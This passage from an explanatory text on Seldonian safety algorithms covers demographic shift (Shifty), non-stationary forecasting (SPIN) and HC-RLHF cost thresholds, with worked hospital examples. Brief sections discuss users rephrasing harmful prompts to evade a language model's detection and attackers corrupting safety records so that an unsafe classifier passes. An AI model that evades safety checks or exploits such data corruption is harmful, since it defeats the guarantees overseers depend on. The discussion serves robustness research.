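Giguere and colleagues designed Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms, for what they call demographic shift. They assume that each group's share may change but that everything within each group stays the same. For the hospital, this means the disease is as common in each group as before, and the classifier still misses the same percentage of each group's cases.

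If the hospital knows the new shares, Shifty multiplies each safety measurement by a weight:

(the group's share of cases after the shift) / (its share of cases in the training data).

A miss in the growing group counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 misses, and a miss among the others counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The expected weighted miss rate is 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% = 12.5%. This equals the miss rate after the shift, even though every record comes from the old population. Shifty then computes an upper bound on the weighted average and returns the classifier only if that bound is within the limit.

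The weights make the average noisier. Suppose a better classifier misses 10% of the group's cases and 6% of the others, which gives a miss rate of 8% after the shift. If its results on the safety data match those rates, it needs about 930 records to pass the *t* test, compared with 500 for an 8% miss rate without weights. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the weights increase the range of a measurement from 1 to 2.5, so the number of records needed rises from 3,750 to about 23,400.

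A hospital that can't predict the new shares can give Shifty a range for each one. Shifty looks for the mix within those ranges that gives the largest upper bound, and it returns the classifier only if that bound is within the limit. With enough data, the original classifier could pass if the range for the group's share stays below 25%. It should fail if the range extends to 40%, where the miss rate is 11%.

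The hospital doesn't have to divide δ among the possible mixes. Once the training data are fixed, the candidate and the mix that is worst for it are fixed too. The candidate can wrongly pass only if the upper bound for that one mix is too low.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and on the Brazilian student records that Thomas and colleagues had used. In the census experiment, the classifier predicted who earned over $50,000, the fairness rules concerned race, and the shift changed the proportions of men and women. Earlier algorithms, including ordinary Seldonian ones, sometimes broke the rules after the shift, while Shifty's models did not. The researchers created the shifts by resampling, so that each shift met Shifty's assumptions. The results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show how often real shifts meet them.

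The paper also claims that, with enough data, Shifty loses no accuracy in the domain tested, but this is less certain. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments and confirmed the fairness results but could not verify the accuracy claim. In his 2021 dissertation, Giguere himself reported lower accuracy and a need for more data under one of the fairness rules.

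### Rules that hold for every mix

The more recent *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) aims for a guarantee that covers a range of mixes without a forecast. It starts from the fact that such rates vary linearly with a group's share of cases. If π is that share, the hospital's miss rate is 5% + 15% × π. The slope is the gap between the two groups' miss rates, so a classifier with no gap has the same miss rate for every mix.

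The method combines several classifiers, each trained for a different mix, and keeps the resulting rate nearly constant and close to a chosen target. The paper uses δ for the permitted average squared distance from that target, not for a failure probability.

The hospital can get similar protection from an ordinary Seldonian algorithm by requiring a miss rate of at most 10% in each group separately. No mix of the two groups can then exceed 10%. As with the rules for missed cases and false alarms, the hospital can test both requirements at the full δ = 0.05. But if only 200 of the 1,000 safety records come from the smaller group, the exact cut-off for that group is 12 misses, or 6%, so the classifier has to perform much better on that group to pass.

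### When more than the mix changes

All these methods fail if the miss rates within the groups change. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the classifier now misses 12% of cases in the larger group instead of 5%. The overall miss rate is then above 10% for every mix of the two groups, and reweighting the old records can't reveal the change.

Medical data often change in several ways at once. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes two applications, one concerning skin conditions and the other the length of hospital stays, in which every aspect of the data differed between settings. Taturyan and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they trained income classifiers in California and tested them in 11 other states. Their method stayed closest to its target, but its rate still varied with the racial mix. They attribute this variation to other differences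 between the states.

Giguere also developed algorithms for more general shifts, which again lose some accuracy and need more data. A general guarantee is harder to meet because it has to allow for worse outcomes. When the group's share rises from 20% to 50%, 30% of the cases are replaced by different ones. If the hospital knows which group the new cases belong to, it can calculate that the miss rate rises by 4.5 percentage points. But if it knows nothing about them, it has to allow for a classifier that misses them all, which would raise the rate by 30 points.

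### Gradual change over time

Past data sometimes reveal a trend. Suppose the hospital's safety records come evenly from the last 12 months, and the classifier's miss rate would have risen steadily over that period from 5% to 10.5%. The average is 7.75%, so the classifier passes the exact test about 80% of the time. But if the trend continues, it will miss 11% of cases next month.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, a Seldonian algorithm that tests a forecast instead of an average. SPIN compares a new policy with an existing one that is known to be safe. From past data, it estimates how well each policy would have done in every past episode (one complete use of the system, such as a day of treatment). It then fits a curve to each series of estimates and extends it into the future, whereas an ordinary test corresponds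 to fitting a horizontal line. SPIN adopts the new policy only if the lower confidence bound on that policy's forecast is above the upper bound on the existing policy's forecast.

The paper writes the failure probability as α and uses δ for the number of episodes between the latest data and the episode being forecast. SPIN guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the policy it returns will do at least as well as the existing one in that episode.

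This requires performance to follow a curve of the type the user chose, apart from independent noise. Chandak and colleagues say that the method doesn't apply if performance can jump, for example when a robot is damaged, or if the system's own past actions cause the change. If the environment could change arbitrarily, they see little hope of any guarantee, because past data would then give no information about future performance.

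They considered a weaker assumption, that the rules of the environment change only slightly from one episode to the next, but small changes can add up within an episode. In their bound, the effect of a change in what follows each action grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each later reward relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to be of much use.

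This problem is harder for language models. Chittepu and colleagues assume that HC-RLHF's prompts come from the same distribution during training and after deployment. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of −4 on ordinary prompts and +6 on harmful ones. If 5% of prompts are harmful, the overall average is −3.5, which is below a limit of zero. If more than 40% are harmful, the average exceeds the limit.

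If that were the only change, Shifty's weights could in principle account for it. But users who rephrase their requests also change what the hostile prompts contain, which breaks Shifty's assumption. They rephrase in response to the model's answers, which SPIN's assumptions rule out.

### Corrupted records

A few false records can also break the guarantee. Suppose someone alters ten of the hospital's safety records so that misses look like correct detections. A classifier whose true miss rate is just above the 10% limit can then pass the exact test with up to 94 real misses, so it passes about 28% of the time.

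If the hospital knows that at most ten records are false, it can restore the 5% limit by lowering the cut-off from 84 misses to 74. But a classifier with a true miss rate of 8% then passes only about 26% of the time, instead of 70%.

The danger is greater in reinforcement learning, where many methods evaluate a new policy using episodes recorded under an old one. They weight each episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy. If an episode has ten actions and the new policy makes each one twice as likely, its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so one false episode can outweigh hundreds of true ones.

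In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied the worst an attacker could do by altering the training data. They found that a couple of Seldonian methods were extremely sensitive to a few corrupted records, and they proposed a more robust algorithm. Its guarantee requires the user to know an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. It also covers accidental errors, as long as the limit is correct.

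### Whether *g* measures the harm

Even with perfect data, δ limits only the behaviour that the user wrote into *g*. The hospital's rule counts every missed case equally. A classifier that misses 8% of cases counts as safe under this rule even if most of the cases it misses are fast-growing tumours, for which a delay is most dangerous. The NeurIPS meta-review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper similarly suggests telling readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements, and that an automated diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

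The gap is wider when *g* depends on another trained model, as in HC-RLHF. There, δ limits the chance of returning a language model whose average cost score is too high, but it doesn't measure how well that score matches people's judgments of harm.

The way Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model also makes the threshold for that score, τ, hard to interpret. From people's comparisons of pairs of answers, the cost model *C* learns to make

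σ(*C*(more harmful answer) − *C*(less harmful answer))

as large as possible, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons exactly as well, but it would turn an average cost of −3 into +2 and make a safe language model unsafe at τ = 0.

The comparisons therefore don't establish that a score of zero separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Safe RLHF, the earlier method, added terms to the training objective that raised the scores of harmful answers and lowered those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves those terms out. Users of HC-RLHF could give the threshold a meaning by having people judge a sample of answers directly and seeing which scores correspond to an acceptable level of harm.

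The researchers also used GPT-4 as a second judge to compare answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that the cost model's scores reflect more than its own quirks. But the comparison can't show whether either model is safe enough, and GPT-4's judgements may differ from people's.
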